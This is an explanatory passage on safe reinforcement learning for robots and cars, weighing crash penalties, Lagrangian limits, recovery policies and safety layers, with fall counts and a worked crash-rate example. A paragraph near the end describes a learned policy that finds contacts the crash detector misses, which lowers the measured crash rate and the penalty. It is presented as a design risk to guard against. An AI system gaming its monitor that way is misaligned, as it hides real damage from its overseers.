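Penalizing the robot each time the safety layer intervenes makes sense if the designer plans to remove the layer, because even a small penalty encourages the policy to brake by itself. If the layer is permanent and reliable, the robot already loses time at each intervention, and a further penalty may make it avoid narrow gaps that it could pass through safely.

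When a permanent safety layer fails very rarely, the learner may never see a failure, so a penalty on each override can stand in for the crash penalty, C. For example, if C is 36,000, representing an hour of repairs, and one override in 1,000 ends in a crash, the expected loss is 36 per override. But if the learner already sees plenty of failures and receives C for each, adding the 36 would count the same harm twice.

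### What the designer still has to supply

Constraints and safety layers replace the choice of the penalty C with other design choices. Both still need a definition of a crash and a way to detect or predict one.

| Approach | What else it needs |
|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | The size of C |
| Lagrangian method | A limit, a step size and enough runs to measure the crash rate |
| Recovery RL | Recorded crashes, a risk threshold and a discount factor for risk |
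| *SafeExplorer* | A working recovery policy, a measure of how far the robot is from a safe posture and the size of the safe region |
| Vignola and colleagues' method | A constraint and a set of plausible models of the robot's motion |

Training the recovery policy can cause more falls than the rest of training. *SafeExplorer* had 255, 43 and 21 times fewer falls than PPO on the three robots, but only about 21, 2 and 3 times fewer after counting the falls from training the recovery policies for a single training run. On another simulated robot, weak recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as PPO had alone, so Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing how often a recovery policy succeeds before training anything with it.

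Safety layers that use a model also need to know where the vehicle is. Honda and colleagues mention earlier work in which a model-based supervisor kept a small real car safe while it learned, and note that the method relied on estimating the car's position.

A faulty detector can do more damage with an adaptive penalty than with a fixed one. If it catches only 80 per cent of crashes, a car that appears to just meet a limit of 0.05 crashes per run actually averages 0.0625. If the car also learns to make a kind of contact that the detector misses, the measured crash rate falls, and the Lagrangian method lowers the penalty for all crashes. With a fixed C, the penalty for detected crashes would stay the same.

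A limit on the crash rate is easier to choose than the penalty C in one respect, because a designer can take it from data outside the reward function. One option is the rate for human drivers in San Francisco, one crash per 24,800 km. But a tester would need the car to drive about 74,000 km without a crash to be 95 per cent confident that it meets this limit, and would have to restart the count if the policy changed.
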